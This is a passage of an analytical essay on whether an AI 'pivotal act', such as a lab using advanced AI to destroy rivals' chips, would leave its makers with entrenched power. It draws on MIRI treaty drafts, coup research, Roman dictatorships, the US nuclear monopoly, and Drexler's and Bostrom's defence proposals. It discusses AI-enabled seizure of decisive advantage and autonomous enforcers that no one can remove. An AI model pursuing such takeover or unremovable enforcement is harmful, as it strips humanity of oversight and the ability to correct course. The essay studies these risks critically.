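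| Years needed to rebuild | Acts needed to cover 30 years | Years the capability must stay ready after the first act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 29 |
| 5 | 6 | 25 |
| 10 | 3 | 20 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 |

The result depends heavily on how thorough the destruction is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the existing chips and their supply chain were gone. Even then, the group would have to act three times and stay ready for twenty years.

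The later acts would probably be harder than the first. Scher and his co-authors, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, cite an estimate that better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed to train an AI to a given level by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a system that took 10^24 arithmetic operations to train at the time of the first act would take about 4 × 10^21 five years later. Training that needed sixteen top-end AI chips would need the equivalent of less than one within three years. Progress would presumably slow if researchers had no large computers to experiment on, but nobody knows by how much, and a single discovery can be worth two years of ordinary progress. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous AI. For its second act to work, a group would have to suppress research as well as hardware, which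 would require monitoring both people and machines.

The group would also have to stay in power. At a 4% chance of removal each year, the illustrative figure used earlier for the people behind an act, it has only a 36% chance of lasting 25 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, until the sixth act, it would need a yearly removal rate of about 0.4%. Entrenchment is therefore a requirement of the plan rather than a side effect. Perhaps the group could lose power to a successor who continued the policy, but the power would then belong to an office with a line of succession. With its standing staff and worldwide network of observers, that office would be a permanent security institution.

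The group might never need to use its capability again. If everyone believed that new chip factories would be destroyed, nobody would build any, and after a few quiet years the act would look finished. The test is whether people could rebuild if they wanted to. If they couldn't, the group still holds its power, which may be most secure when nobody challenges it.

### Acts that leave an enforcer behind

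A group could leave behind an automated system that prevents rebuilding, instead of acting again every few years. The long-lived machines in the discussion of Critch's post were a crude version of this, and so was Yudkowsky's system that allows no more than one networked GPU. The human part might then be over in a week, and the group could retire while its machines went on enforcing the rule.

A fixed enforcer would have trouble keeping up with evasion. Participants in the discussion with Yudkowsky pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the work of GPUs, and that chip designers would study what the machines were looking for and design around it. The reply was that the makers might need further moves, but that anyone who could build such machines could make those moves too. That is probably right, but then the act does not end with the release of the machines, because somebody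 has to notice the evasion and update the rule. If the machines do this themselves, they have to learn, and a system that learns for decades may drift from what its makers intended.

The power that remains after the act depends on whether the enforcer obeys anyone. If it does, whoever gives the orders can do far more than ban chips. Yudkowsky remarked that if one could build machines that searched the whole Earth for GPUs and destroyed them safely, it would probably not be much harder to have them destroy other things, or threaten to. If the enforcer obeys nobody, no small group holds the power, so strictly speaking nobody's power is entrenched. But the rest of humanity is no better off, since there is no official to persuade or vote out. Of the acts discussed here, building such an enforcer comes closest to lock-in, because the ban would stay in force even if every person alive wanted it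 lifted.

In his follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch looked for a less unilateral route to the same result. Yudkowsky asked in reply who would control the AI drones that did the enforcing, and whether "this world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. The question of control applies just as well to his own example of burning GPUs, which he said he had used to be frank about how frightening such plans are, because a vague plan always sounds less frightening.

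### Why a weak act would not be enough

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* rejects the hope of an act so modest that leftover power is hardly an issue: "There are no pivotal weak acts." Yudkowsky means an act that would stop every other AGI project from destroying the world, that needs only an AI too weak to be dangerous, and that people can't already carry out without better AI. He gives the example of a language model that posts well-informed arguments on social media. It might improve public debate, but it wouldn't stop a careless laboratory.

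Yudkowsky argues that the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would like to stop them. If ordinary human cleverness were enough, somebody could stop them now. So the group has to rely on a system that can find and carry out plans its operators could not have come up with, and such a system is too capable for weakness to keep it safe. The group also can't easily restrict the system to one harmless use. Yudkowsky compares this to building a program that can drive red cars but not blue ones, which is hard because whatever lets it drive red cars also lets it drive blue ones.

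He doesn't prove that weak acts are impossible, but he notes that people have looked for one without success and says there is no reason to expect one to exist. A sceptic in the discussion of Critch's post used the same kind of evidence to argue against pivotal acts in general. The sceptic said that if the approach were workable, there should be at least one example that looked both good and achievable, and had never heard of any. The sceptic allowed that MIRI might have been keeping a workable plan secret because it was dangerous to publish, but said self-delusion was also possible.

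If Yudkowsky is right, premise 1 becomes harder to defend, because every pivotal act that works requires a system able to overpower all rival developers, and a capability that general remains after the task is complete. A group that has destroyed the world's AI chips still has the AI that planned the operation. The group could delete the system, but not if the act has to be repeated or enforced. Keeping the system also means maintaining it. Yudkowsky likens an AGI doing something pivotal to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that keep it stable. Keeping such a core stable for thirty years is a much bigger task than keeping it stable for a week.

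### What MIRI proposes now

MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with pivotal acts, no longer has a pivotal act as its main plan. MIRI (2025) says it worked mostly on technical alignment research until about 2022 and has since turned to raising the alarm. MIRI (2024) says it changed strategy in 2023 and began trying to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of MIRI, made this case to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

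The book has an online companion, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which the organisation offers as an illustration for governments to improve on. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-member council, including fixed seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. States would have to put every sizeable cluster of AI chips under monitoring. They could also take "Protective Actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Each action is meant to be short. A state that used force would have to announce what would make it stop, either as it began or as soon as security allowed, and it could not annex or permanently occupy territory.

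Each strike would thus resemble a small pivotal act with a definite end, but the treaty's stated duration is unlimited. A state could leave after twelve months' notice, but would first have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still be a legitimate target if it tried to build superintelligence.

The agreement that Scher and his co-authors published in November 2025 would start with a smaller group. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, that governs by unanimous consent. A technical body would track chips and check how people use them. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The two governments would review the arrangement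 with the other members every three years.

Scher and colleagues intend this agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a several-year record of solving alignment problems, a settled consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. So even if everything went well, another international body might replace the one created by this agreement.

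MIRI acknowledges that centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers could all help an authoritarian government. It argues that the present course is worse, because whoever first built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. That argument is aimed at an unrestricted race, but a pivotal act by a single laboratory would also begin with about that many people in charge. MIRI's proposal divides the power among governments that distrust each other, which may make it harder for any one of them to abuse, but it doesn't make the enforcement temporary.

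No government has adopted either text, and Scher and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that the political will did not yet exist. By autumn 2026, MIRI was citing calls from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand of their employees for a possible industry slowdown.

Ending such a treaty could be as hard as starting it. Under the version that accompanies the book, the agency's council could loosen particular thresholds by majority vote, but changing the main text would require every member state's consent. MIRI made amendments difficult on purpose, so that short-term pressure could not weaken the restrictions. A single government could therefore block the ban's formal repeal even after all the others had concluded that repeal was safe. The others might still withdraw. MIRI points out in its notes that the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles also had unlimited duration,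 and the United States withdrew from it in 2019.

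## Whether those who carry out the act give up the power afterwards

Even when an act needs no upkeep, finishing it does not remove the group's ability to act again. Premise 2 is that the group would give up that ability or that others would take it away.

### What the group still has

A laboratory that destroyed its rivals' advanced chips would still have its own chips and its AI, and its lead would have grown. If rebuilding took ten years, rivals who had been a year behind would be ten or more years behind. Its staff would still know how to build such an AI and would have learned which governments' defences it can get past.

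Outsiders would find it hard to check a laboratory's claim that it had deleted the system. After South Africa dismantled the six nuclear bombs it had built, around 1990, international inspectors compared the country's records of enriched uranium with the uranium they found. An AI model is a file, and copying it uses up nothing that an inspector could count. Inspectors could count chips instead. A laboratory that handed over nearly all its chips would give up most of its power for as long as somebody else guarded them, although its staff would still know how to train a replacement.

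Some ways of giving up power would also undo the act. If the laboratory published its model and methods, it would lose its lead, but every careless developer would gain the means to cause the disaster the act was supposed to prevent. A group that takes the danger seriously will therefore want to hand its power to a particular recipient, and will have to decide whom to trust.

### Why a promise to step down is hard to believe

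The group might promise beforehand to give up its power. Political scientists would call this a commitment problem, because the group would later have reason to break its promise and nobody could make it comply. A bank believes a borrower's promise to repay because a court can seize the borrower's house, but no court could enforce a promise against a group able to overpower every government.

*Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov, 2011) gives a simple model of how the leader of a successful coup chooses between trying to keep power and calling elections. Trying to keep power is worth 1 to the leader if it succeeds, which happens with probability β, and 0 if it fails. Calling elections is worth t, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much the leader likes the policies the median voter would choose. The leader tries to keep power whenever β is at least t.

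A leader with t = 0.6 and an even chance of holding on (β = 0.5) will call elections, since 0.5 is less than 0.6. The same leader will stay if the chance of holding on rises to 95%, and may still have been sincere in promising elections from a weaker position. A group with a decisive strategic advantage would have a β close to 1, so in this model it would step down only if it liked what would follow nearly as much as ruling.

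Some people would give up the power afterwards. Researchers who only wanted to prevent extinction might dislike governing and care about keeping their word. But ambitious people would make the same promises, and outsiders would have to judge before the act which kind they were dealing with.

Fear of punishment makes stepping down less attractive even to people who don't want to rule. If a leader values stepping down safely at t = 0.6 and prison at 0, a 30% chance of prison after elections reduces the value of calling them to 0.42. Goemans (2014) notes in *A coup for democracy?* that General Salou Djibo, who led Niger's coup in 2010, secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters before holding elections. A laboratory that had attacked data centres in dozens of countries would need immunity from all of them, and later governments might revoke it. The governments would also have a commitment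 problem, because nothing would hold them to the bargain once the laboratory had disarmed.

Fear of being overthrown can also lead a leader to give up power. *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch, 2023) cites a count in which 36.6% of leaders who lost power irregularly were in prison or dead within a year, compared with 2% of those who left by regular means. A leader who expects a coup or an uprising therefore has good reason to arrange an orderly exit. That reason disappears if nobody can overthrow the leader.

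The group may also fear that the danger will return. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger show how a continuing threat can prolong emergency rule. *Engaging with Sahelian Transitions* (Koné and Zahar, 2026) describes how the military governments there extended their leaders' mandates by five years, set no date for elections and left open the possibility of further extensions. The governments justify their authoritarian rule partly by the need for unity against terrorism. They have not stopped the attacks. In 2026 armed groups struck the airport in Niger's capital and besieged Mali's capital. A ruler can keep using this justification for as long as the threat lasts, even if it lasts because the ruler's own policy is failing.

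People who had carried out a pivotal act could make the same case, perhaps with more conviction. They would believe that everyone else had nearly let humanity die, and they would also decide when the danger was over.

### A world government that nobody planned

A group might also end up ruling without intending to. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Every such project has to decide whose instructions its AGI will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would settle unclear cases and could change the rules. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control systems that might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Unless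 others intervened in time, the project would have a decisive strategic advantage. It could publish the model or give it to political leaders, but "that would be the project's choice".

This can happen without a pivotal act. A project that carried one out would be closer to it, since it would already have crippled its rivals.

MacAskill and Hadshar call their note work in progress and don't predict this outcome. Whether it happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress continues, how much of it the project can achieve without outside suppliers, and who runs the project. They consider a private company the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once it looks too powerful.

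That gives premise 2 some of its best support, since the group would not need to be willing to step down. But a company that could destroy chips all over the world against their owners' will might also be able to resist its own government, so the government would probably have to step in before the act or very soon after it. If the government succeeded, it would gain the power the company lost. Premise 2 would then be true of the people who carried out the act, but the same capability would belong to an organisation that also had an army, courts and police.

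Other countries could threaten war against a government that held such a system, or refuse to sell it parts for making chips, until it shared the model. MacAskill and Hadshar expect these threats to work less well against a coalition that includes the whole chip supply chain. They still prefer that several democracies share control, under an interim agreement that the members would have to renegotiate after some years. They assume a 20% chance of an attempt to make the project autocratic if a single leader is in charge. If four leaders all had to take part, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

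The calculation assumes that the four leaders go wrong independently. A commenter replied that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so parties in several democracies might compete for control of the project as if they belonged to one country. If a single movement had a 5% chance of capturing all four governments, the risk would be at least 5%, about thirty times the original figure. Another commenter pointed out that nobody has tested democratic government when elected people could seize so much power so quickly.

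### A struggle among the winners

Removing every outside rival may start a contest inside the group. Thomas Cederborg's forum post *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes how this could happen, deliberately starting from very favourable assumptions. A team keeps enhancing its own intelligence, giving each new version of the treatment to only a quarter of its members in case it has side effects. The team then builds a limited AI that runs their minds as software, keeps them sane, and permanently removes the threat from competing projects. They now have unlimited time to design a "sovereign" AI, which would reshape the world according to the goal they give it. The limited AI will let them launch the sovereign AI if a majority votes in favour. A majority can also take away a member's vote, in case an enhancement goes wrong.

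The most recently enhanced members then discover that the treatment has changed their values. If the others find out, they may disenfranchise the changed members, who would then have no influence over a decision that shapes everything afterwards. The changed members' best chance is to get the group to launch a sovereign AI before anyone notices. A popular design already exists, though nobody has studied it properly. They are the most capable members of the group and may well be able to persuade the rest. They can truthfully argue that waiting is dangerous because a later enhancement might produce someone who hides alien values.

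The untested design could have a terrible flaw. Cederborg's example is Parliamentarian CEV, a well-known proposal for giving an AI goals based on what all of humanity would want. He says it would have given extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and that this went unnoticed for years.

The same pressure can arise without enhanced minds or secrets. In another version, ordinary people control the limited AI, and launching a sovereign AI takes a two-thirds majority in a referendum. Suppose 70% favour one design and their share falls by a percentage point each year. After four years they can no longer win the vote. Even if their opponents never threaten them, the supporters could feel that they must launch the AI before they have finished checking its design.

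Cederborg accepts that each added detail makes a scenario less likely. He wants to show that at least one such path exists, and that people should start studying the goals they might give a sovereign AI. The story about enhanced minds is weak as a forecast, but the referendum version assumes only that people disagree, that they can make a permanent choice, and that some of them expect to lose influence.

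In both versions, the people in control give up their power, as premise 2 requires. But they give it to a machine that no one may ever be able to remove, so the handover produces the most entrenched outcome.

### Restoring an order or founding one

Whether a group steps down may depend on what it thinks its power is for. In *Dictatorship* (1921), the German jurist Carl Schmitt distinguished between commissary and sovereign dictators. A commissary dictator is appointed by an existing authority to deal with a particular danger. He may suspend the law, but only to save the existing legal order, and his commission ends when the danger does. A sovereign dictator sees that order as the problem and uses his power to prepare a new one. Since he can't appeal to the constitution he is getting rid of, he claims to act for the people, who will supposedly approve the next one.

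Schmitt's main example of sovereign dictatorship was the French National Convention. In 1793 it set aside the constitution it had just drafted and declared that the government would be revolutionary until peace came. Schmitt later joined the Nazi party and defended Hitler's rule, but the distinction is still useful.

When a war or a riot was too much for the two consuls of the early Roman Republic, the Senate asked one of them to name a dictator to deal with it. The dictator could serve for at most six months. Livy tells how Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day. The story is partly legend, but the Romans appointed dozens of dictators over the next two and a half centuries, sometimes just to hold an election, and none of them turned the office into permanent rule.

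Machiavelli thought the Roman dictatorship worked because the dictator had a short term and a specific task, and had no authority to abolish the Republic's other institutions. The consuls, the Senate and the common people's tribunes remained in place. The dictator also commanded an army of citizens who expected to go home.

Sulla became dictator in 82 BC after winning a civil war with soldiers loyal to him. His task was to write laws and settle the state, and he had no time limit. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, enlarged the Senate and took away most of the tribunes' power. He resigned within about three years.

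Sulla's resignation is the best historical case for premise 2, because nobody in Rome could have forced him to go. But he risked little by resigning. He had killed many of the people who might have punished him, his allies ran the Senate under his new laws, and tens of thousands of his veterans were living on land he had confiscated for them. In Goemans and Marinov's terms, his t was unusually high. His settlement also held up poorly. He died in 78 BC, and by 70 BC the tribunes had their old powers back.

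Caesar reportedly said that Sulla had not known his political ABC when he gave up the dictatorship. Ancient writers report that Caesar marched on Rome in 49 BC partly because he feared prosecution if he gave up his command, though historians disagree about how much this mattered. He first held the dictatorship for eleven days, and was then appointed for a year, then for ten years, and in early 44 BC for life. A group of senators killed him that March, and Mark Antony had the dictatorship abolished soon afterwards.

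Abolishing the dictatorship did not restore the Republic. Antony and Caesar's heir Octavian defeated the assassins in 42 BC, divided the empire between them and later went to war with each other, much as Cederborg would expect of a group with no outside rivals left. Octavian won and ruled for about four decades under the name Augustus. He declined to be dictator and instead combined the powers of several ordinary offices.

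A laboratory that carried out a pivotal act alone would have no commission from anyone, so nobody would have the authority to declare its task complete. If it destroyed the world's chips to delay AI development by ten years, and otherwise left governments as they were, it would resemble a commissary dictator, who takes power temporarily to protect the existing order, except that it would have appointed itself. If it permanently forbade every state to build certain machines, it would be founding a new order, and founders usually want to make sure that their order survives. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, it would also face no pressure from troops who wanted to go home.

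### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945, when it first tested an atomic bomb, until the Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with the weapon. It didn't use this lead to rule the world, which might suggest that people can hold a decisive advantage without exploiting it.

Some people in the United States and elsewhere wanted to use the American monopoly on atomic weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project that built the bomb, wrote soon after the Second World War that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. That would have been close to what is now called a pivotal act. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy.

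The American government instead offered to give up its nuclear monopoly if certain conditions were met. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

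The Soviet Union instead wanted atomic bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Both governments faced a commitment problem. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and abandon its bomb project while trusting the Americans to disarm later. The Soviet plan would have reversed the order, with the Americans disarming first and trusting the Soviet Union to accept inspectors later. Historians still disagree about how seriously Washington meant its offer.

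The United States may have held back because its atomic monopoly was not decisive. It had nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947. In 1949 a military committee studied a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities and concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into western Europe. If that is why the United States held back, the case is weak evidence of how people would act with a system that could win.

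American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. Groves had guessed that the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, and American intelligence considered 1953 the most likely date. People who expect to stay ahead for years can put off a terrible decision. The group behind a pivotal act would probably feel much more rushed, since according to MIRI rivals would catch up within a year or two.

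Other explanations give more weight to politics and morality. The public wanted its soldiers home, an unprovoked attack would have looked too much like Pearl Harbor, and Truman had to answer to Congress and voters. These restraints could apply to an AI project run by a democratic government, but a small private team acting in secret would escape most of them.

Whichever explanation is right, the United States did not give up the bomb. In 1946 Congress even stopped the country from sharing atomic secrets with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb. The American monopoly ended because the Soviet Union built its own bomb, with some help from spies. A successful pivotal act would prevent anyone else from catching up in this way, because that is its purpose.

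### What happens after coups

Soldiers who overthrow a government can keep power or hand it over. Goemans and Marinov identified 233 successful coups between 1960 and 2004 and measured how long each country took to hold a competitive election, meaning one with opposition parties in which the leader's own office was at stake. Of the 167 coups in their analysis that took place by 1990, 25% led to such an election within five years, compared with 74% of the 43 between 1991 and 2004. In both periods, the coup leader was out of power after roughly three-quarters of the post-coup elections for which they had data.

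They attribute the change to foreign aid. Once the Cold War ended, Western governments began to demand elections after coups, and poor countries could no longer turn to Moscow. The countries that relied most on Western aid then held elections soonest, which had not been the case before 1991. The published version of this research, *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans, 2013), reaches the same overall conclusion.

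Other political scientists have studied whether coups against dictatorships produce democracies. Of the successful coups from 1950 to 1989, 14% did so within two years, compared with 40% of those from 1990 to 2015. But half of the successful coups in the later period replaced one dictatorship with another.

Researchers also disagree about whether the coups caused the democracies that followed. Comparing each regime only with itself at other times shows no reliable link between coups and democracy. Critics say this method ignores juntas that left quickly, because a junta that lasts a year or two has no period without a recent coup for comparison. Comparing each country with itself instead shows a positive link after 1989. The difference results from four short-lived regimes, in Egypt, Guinea-Bissau, Haiti and Niger, which are too few to establish a general law about what soldiers do with power.

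Dahl and Gleditsch try to explain why the results vary. They find that coups tend to lead towards democracy when many people are already protesting, because new rulers with divided supporters need allies and may have to make concessions. Without such protests, successful coups tend to lead to more autocracy.

*West Africa Accounts for Nearly Two-thirds of Military Coups* reports on a study of 32 cases between 1989 and 2017, and juntas left executive power in half of them. *Military coups in Africa*, an article in The Conversation on the same research, calls withdrawal necessary but not sufficient for a transition to democracy.

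Coup leaders can also leave office without giving up power. In *The Return of Military Regimes* (2024), Powell shows that African armies used to hand power to a civilian soon after a coup, but warns that soldiers sometimes remained influential or came back later. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, cite a median of 22 days before the handover for coups between 2002 and 2020. They count eleven coups in Africa from 2020 to 2025, none of which had restored civilian rule by March 2026. Chad and Gabon held elections, but these kept the coup leaders in power.

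Many recent juntas began by promising to hand over power. Military leaders in the Sahel pledged to hold elections soon, then repeatedly postponed them (Inclusive Peace, 2026). Guinea's transitional charter barred every member of the junta from standing for election, as CSIS's *Cementing Junta Rule* explains, but a referendum in September 2025 changed the rules. In December the coup leader, Mamadi Doumbouya, won a seven-year term with 86.7% of the vote after the authorities had barred leading opponents, according to International IDEA's *Coup leader wins presidential election after barring key opponents* (2025). After Guinea-Bissau's junta promised to leave within a year, the Baker Institute's *Guinea-Bissau coup* described such timelines as "increasingly symbolic rather than binding".

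Outside pressure has weakened as well. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African bloc that was demanding elections, and Koné and Zahar say this freed their rulers from external constraints. The three countries have also found other partners, including Russia, China and Türkiye. Foreign support had also helped Egypt's generals after their 2013 coup, when Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states offered them $12 billion (Oxford University Press, 2016).

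Coup leaders who want to stay in power often fail, though. Dahl and Gleditsch report that fewer than 70% are still in power the following year, fewer than half after two years, and fewer than a quarter after six. If the shares are close to a half and a quarter, about 29% are removed each year in the first two years and about 16% in the next four. New rulers are easiest to remove early on, before they have dealt with their rivals.

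### Why coups say little about a global act

The share of coups followed by competitive elections rose from 25% to 74% when outside governments changed their policy, but it is again far lower among the recent African coups, so there is no stable rate to apply to a pivotal act. If foreign donors explain the 74% figure, it is the least relevant, because a group that had overpowered the world would have no foreign donors.

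The high removal rates may not carry over to a pivotal act either. Other officers overthrow many coup leaders, who cannot rule without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. A group whose AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials would have fewer people to fear, though its own members might still turn on one another.

In some ways, giving up power would be easier after a pivotal act than after a coup. A coup leader takes over the ministries, the budget and the army, and somebody has to rebuild a civilian government before he can leave. A laboratory that had destroyed the world's AI chips might not be governing anything. Existing governments would still be running, so it could step back without leaving a gap. People who overthrow a government usually want to run it, or want someone else to, whereas a group trying to prevent extinction might have no such wish. However, no one has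 data on how people with that motive behave when they hold that much power.

However, the people who attempt a pivotal act would be self-selected. Goemans points out that plotters who would lose out from elections have less reason to attempt a coup when they expect donors to insist on elections, and there were fewer coups after 1992. Nobody could impose such a condition on a group that expected to overpower everyone. The prospect of a pivotal act could therefore attract people who wanted to save the world and also people who wanted to rule it but would claim the same motive.

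## Whether defensive AI services need a permanent coercive institution

Premise 3 is that defensive AI services, the alternative to a pivotal act, need a permanent institution that can coerce people. But permanent work doesn't have to be coercive. A city must treat its drinking water for as long as people live there, yet the engineers who do it don't force anyone to do anything. Coercion can also be temporary. Wartime rationing coerces a whole population, but it stops some time after the war. Even work that is both permanent and coercive can be divided among many organisations. Thousands of separate forces do police work, and no police chief can impose decisions on the world.

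A standing security apparatus would be permanent and coercive, and it would be hardest to remove if no other body could do its work. Drexler's proposal implies only some of these features.

### Drexler's four steps

Drexler assumes that superintelligent services will exist before anyone builds a dangerous AGI agent, so the defenders can prepare before anyone is able to oppose them. They begin with a design contest in physical simulations, where one group of AI services looks for ways to attack and another designs defences against them. Drexler would deliberately favour the attackers by assuming that an attack works wherever the physics is uncertain. But the defenders get as large an advantage in equipment as they need, because the contest is meant to show how much they would need to block every attack with plenty to spare. A thorough contest would cover designs for nearly every weapon that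 the laws of physics allow.

The defenders then build the winning services and deploy them early, with more equipment and computing power than they expect to need. So far nothing has to be permanent, although a surprising invention would presumably reopen the contest.

Drexler then calls for "ongoing" surveillance and "ongoing" security measures, with no end date. The surveillance is meant to reliably establish the most an untrustworthy actor could physically do, which is a narrower aim than finding out what the actor thinks. For example, an inspector who knows how much enriched uranium a factory holds can rule out a secret stock of ten bombs without reading anybody's letters. The security measures then prevent whatever threats remain within that limit.

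Drexler says that crude measures might need strong interventions or strict limits on people's physical resources, whereas well-designed ones "could presumably employ milder interventions and constraints". He doesn't argue for this, but one reason to believe it is that good information lets defenders restrict only what is dangerous. If they can't tell a dangerous data centre from a harmless one, they have to restrict both. But being selective requires defenders to know more about everybody, and detailed knowledge of what everyone owns and can do is itself a source of power.

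Drexler doesn't assume that a single world government would run the services, since his list of unanswered questions includes the "potential diversity of coexisting frameworks of law". The list also includes the entrenchment of constitutional orders. A service that reliably stops armed attacks will stop rebels as well as invaders. Even if its operators are impartial and never abuse their position, they will protect whichever governments exist when the service starts, including governments that deserve to fall.

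### From verified software to armed force

Defences range from passive ones, which coerce no one, to active enforcement, which works by watching people and stopping them. These defences give their operators very different amounts of power.

| Measure | How it protects | Power it gives the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software | Rules out whole classes of flaws in a program | Almost none after release, unless the operator also controls updates |
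| Finding and patching flaws | Closes holes before attackers use them | Early knowledge of holes that are still open |
| Air filters and disease detection | Slow outbreaks and reveal them early | Health data, which may identify people |
| Screening by suppliers | Keeps suspicious customers from buying DNA, chips or AI services | A veto over who may do certain work |
| Inspection | Reveals forbidden work in laboratories and data centres | Access to other people's secrets |
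| Seizure and shutdown | Takes equipment away or turns it off | Control over everyone who depends on it |
| Armed force | Destroys what owners refuse to give up | The ability to overrule governments |

Drexler's example of verified software is seL4, a small core for operating systems. In 2009, its developers announced a mathematical proof that its code does what its specification says. The work took about twenty person-years for fewer than ten thousand lines of code. The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as expected, and it can't stop an employee from giving away a password, so Drexler overstates such guarantees when he calls them "unhackable". But if AI made these proofs take much less work, a hospital could install proven software and have no further obligation to its makers.

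Patching is passive for the people it protects, but whoever finds a flaw can exploit it until the patch arrives. An organisation that always learned first about every flaw in the world's software would be a formidable attacker if it chose to be. Disease detection has a milder version of this problem. Officials who test residents individually for a new virus learn far more about each of them than they would from testing the city's sewage, which reveals very little about any one person.

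The operator's power rises sharply at screening, because it is the first measure in the table that lets somebody say no. But nearly all of the measures need ongoing work, since filters clog, programmers write new code, and inspectors have to come back. We can therefore infer little about how much power defence concentrates from the fact that it never ends.

Passive measures can also reduce the need for active ones. If a building's air filters keep an engineered virus from spreading, the police have less reason to search home laboratories. But this works only where potential victims can protect themselves. No filter or patch will stop a nuclear explosion, which is why governments control uranium instead.

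### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the main argument that passive defence will not be enough. He describes a "semi-anarchic default condition" with three features. Governments can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop a small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests conflict. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom hypothesises that advancing technology will very probably devastate civilisation unless the world gets far enough out of this condition.

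An example with invented figures shows why ordinary policing might fail. Suppose a million people could make a weapon that kills millions, and one in a million of them tries each year. Police who stop 99% of attempts would then miss an average of one a century. If better tools let a billion people make the weapon, there would be a thousand attempts a year, and the same police would miss ten. To get back to one miss a century, they would have to stop 99.999% of attempts.

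Bostrom doubts that the world could avoid this by restricting technology in general or by improving people's motives. A halt to research would have to work everywhere, and even a large fall in the number of would-be mass murderers would leave some. He therefore concentrates on extremely effective preventive policing, which would catch people before they used weapons that individuals can make, and on global governance. The latter deals with dangers that come from governments, such as a weapon that rewards whichever country strikes first. The two are connected because one country that policed its citizens badly could endanger all the others.

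Bostrom illustrates what preventive policing might involve by imagining that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, around the neck. AI would analyse the recordings as they come in and alert a human officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of global output.

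The name of the device is ironic, and Bostrom acknowledges the dangers. A despotic government could use the same system to crush its opponents, and a world government might become an inescapable global tyranny. He doesn't claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true. He presents it as a considerable reason in favour of surveillance and global governance. This reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is, and it has to be weighed against the reasons to oppose them.

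Timing matters most for entrenchment. Bostrom points out that in some scenarios the surveillance has to be in place before anyone invents the dangerous technology, so the founders would be acting on a forecast. If years then passed without an attack, critics might cite that as a reason to close the system, and its defenders would cite it as evidence that the system was working.

He also considers narrower measures for particular dangers. Governments could require background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. These measures are coercive, but they affect thousands of people rather than billions, and a biology regulator doesn't need to monitor everyone else. However, they protect only against dangers that somebody has anticipated.

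Solving the alignment problem would not remove this case for coercion. Nielsen (2025) argues that superintelligence is fundamentally dangerous because it confers power and makes dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not any AI escapes control. If he is right, an AI that obeys a dangerous user is also dangerous, and defensive work would continue long after there were no misaligned systems left.

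### Defence in many hands

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc. It calls for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, and preferring those that work without a central authority. His examples include vaccines, better indoor air, secure hardware and software, and tools that help people judge what they read online. He thinks societies stay free more easily where defence is easy, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

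This approach is attractive because nobody has to decide whom to trust. Good filters protect the residents of a building whether their government is kind or cruel, and they don't make that government stronger. If d/acc covered every serious threat, premise 3 would be false. Defence would still be permanent, but it would need little coercion and no central body.

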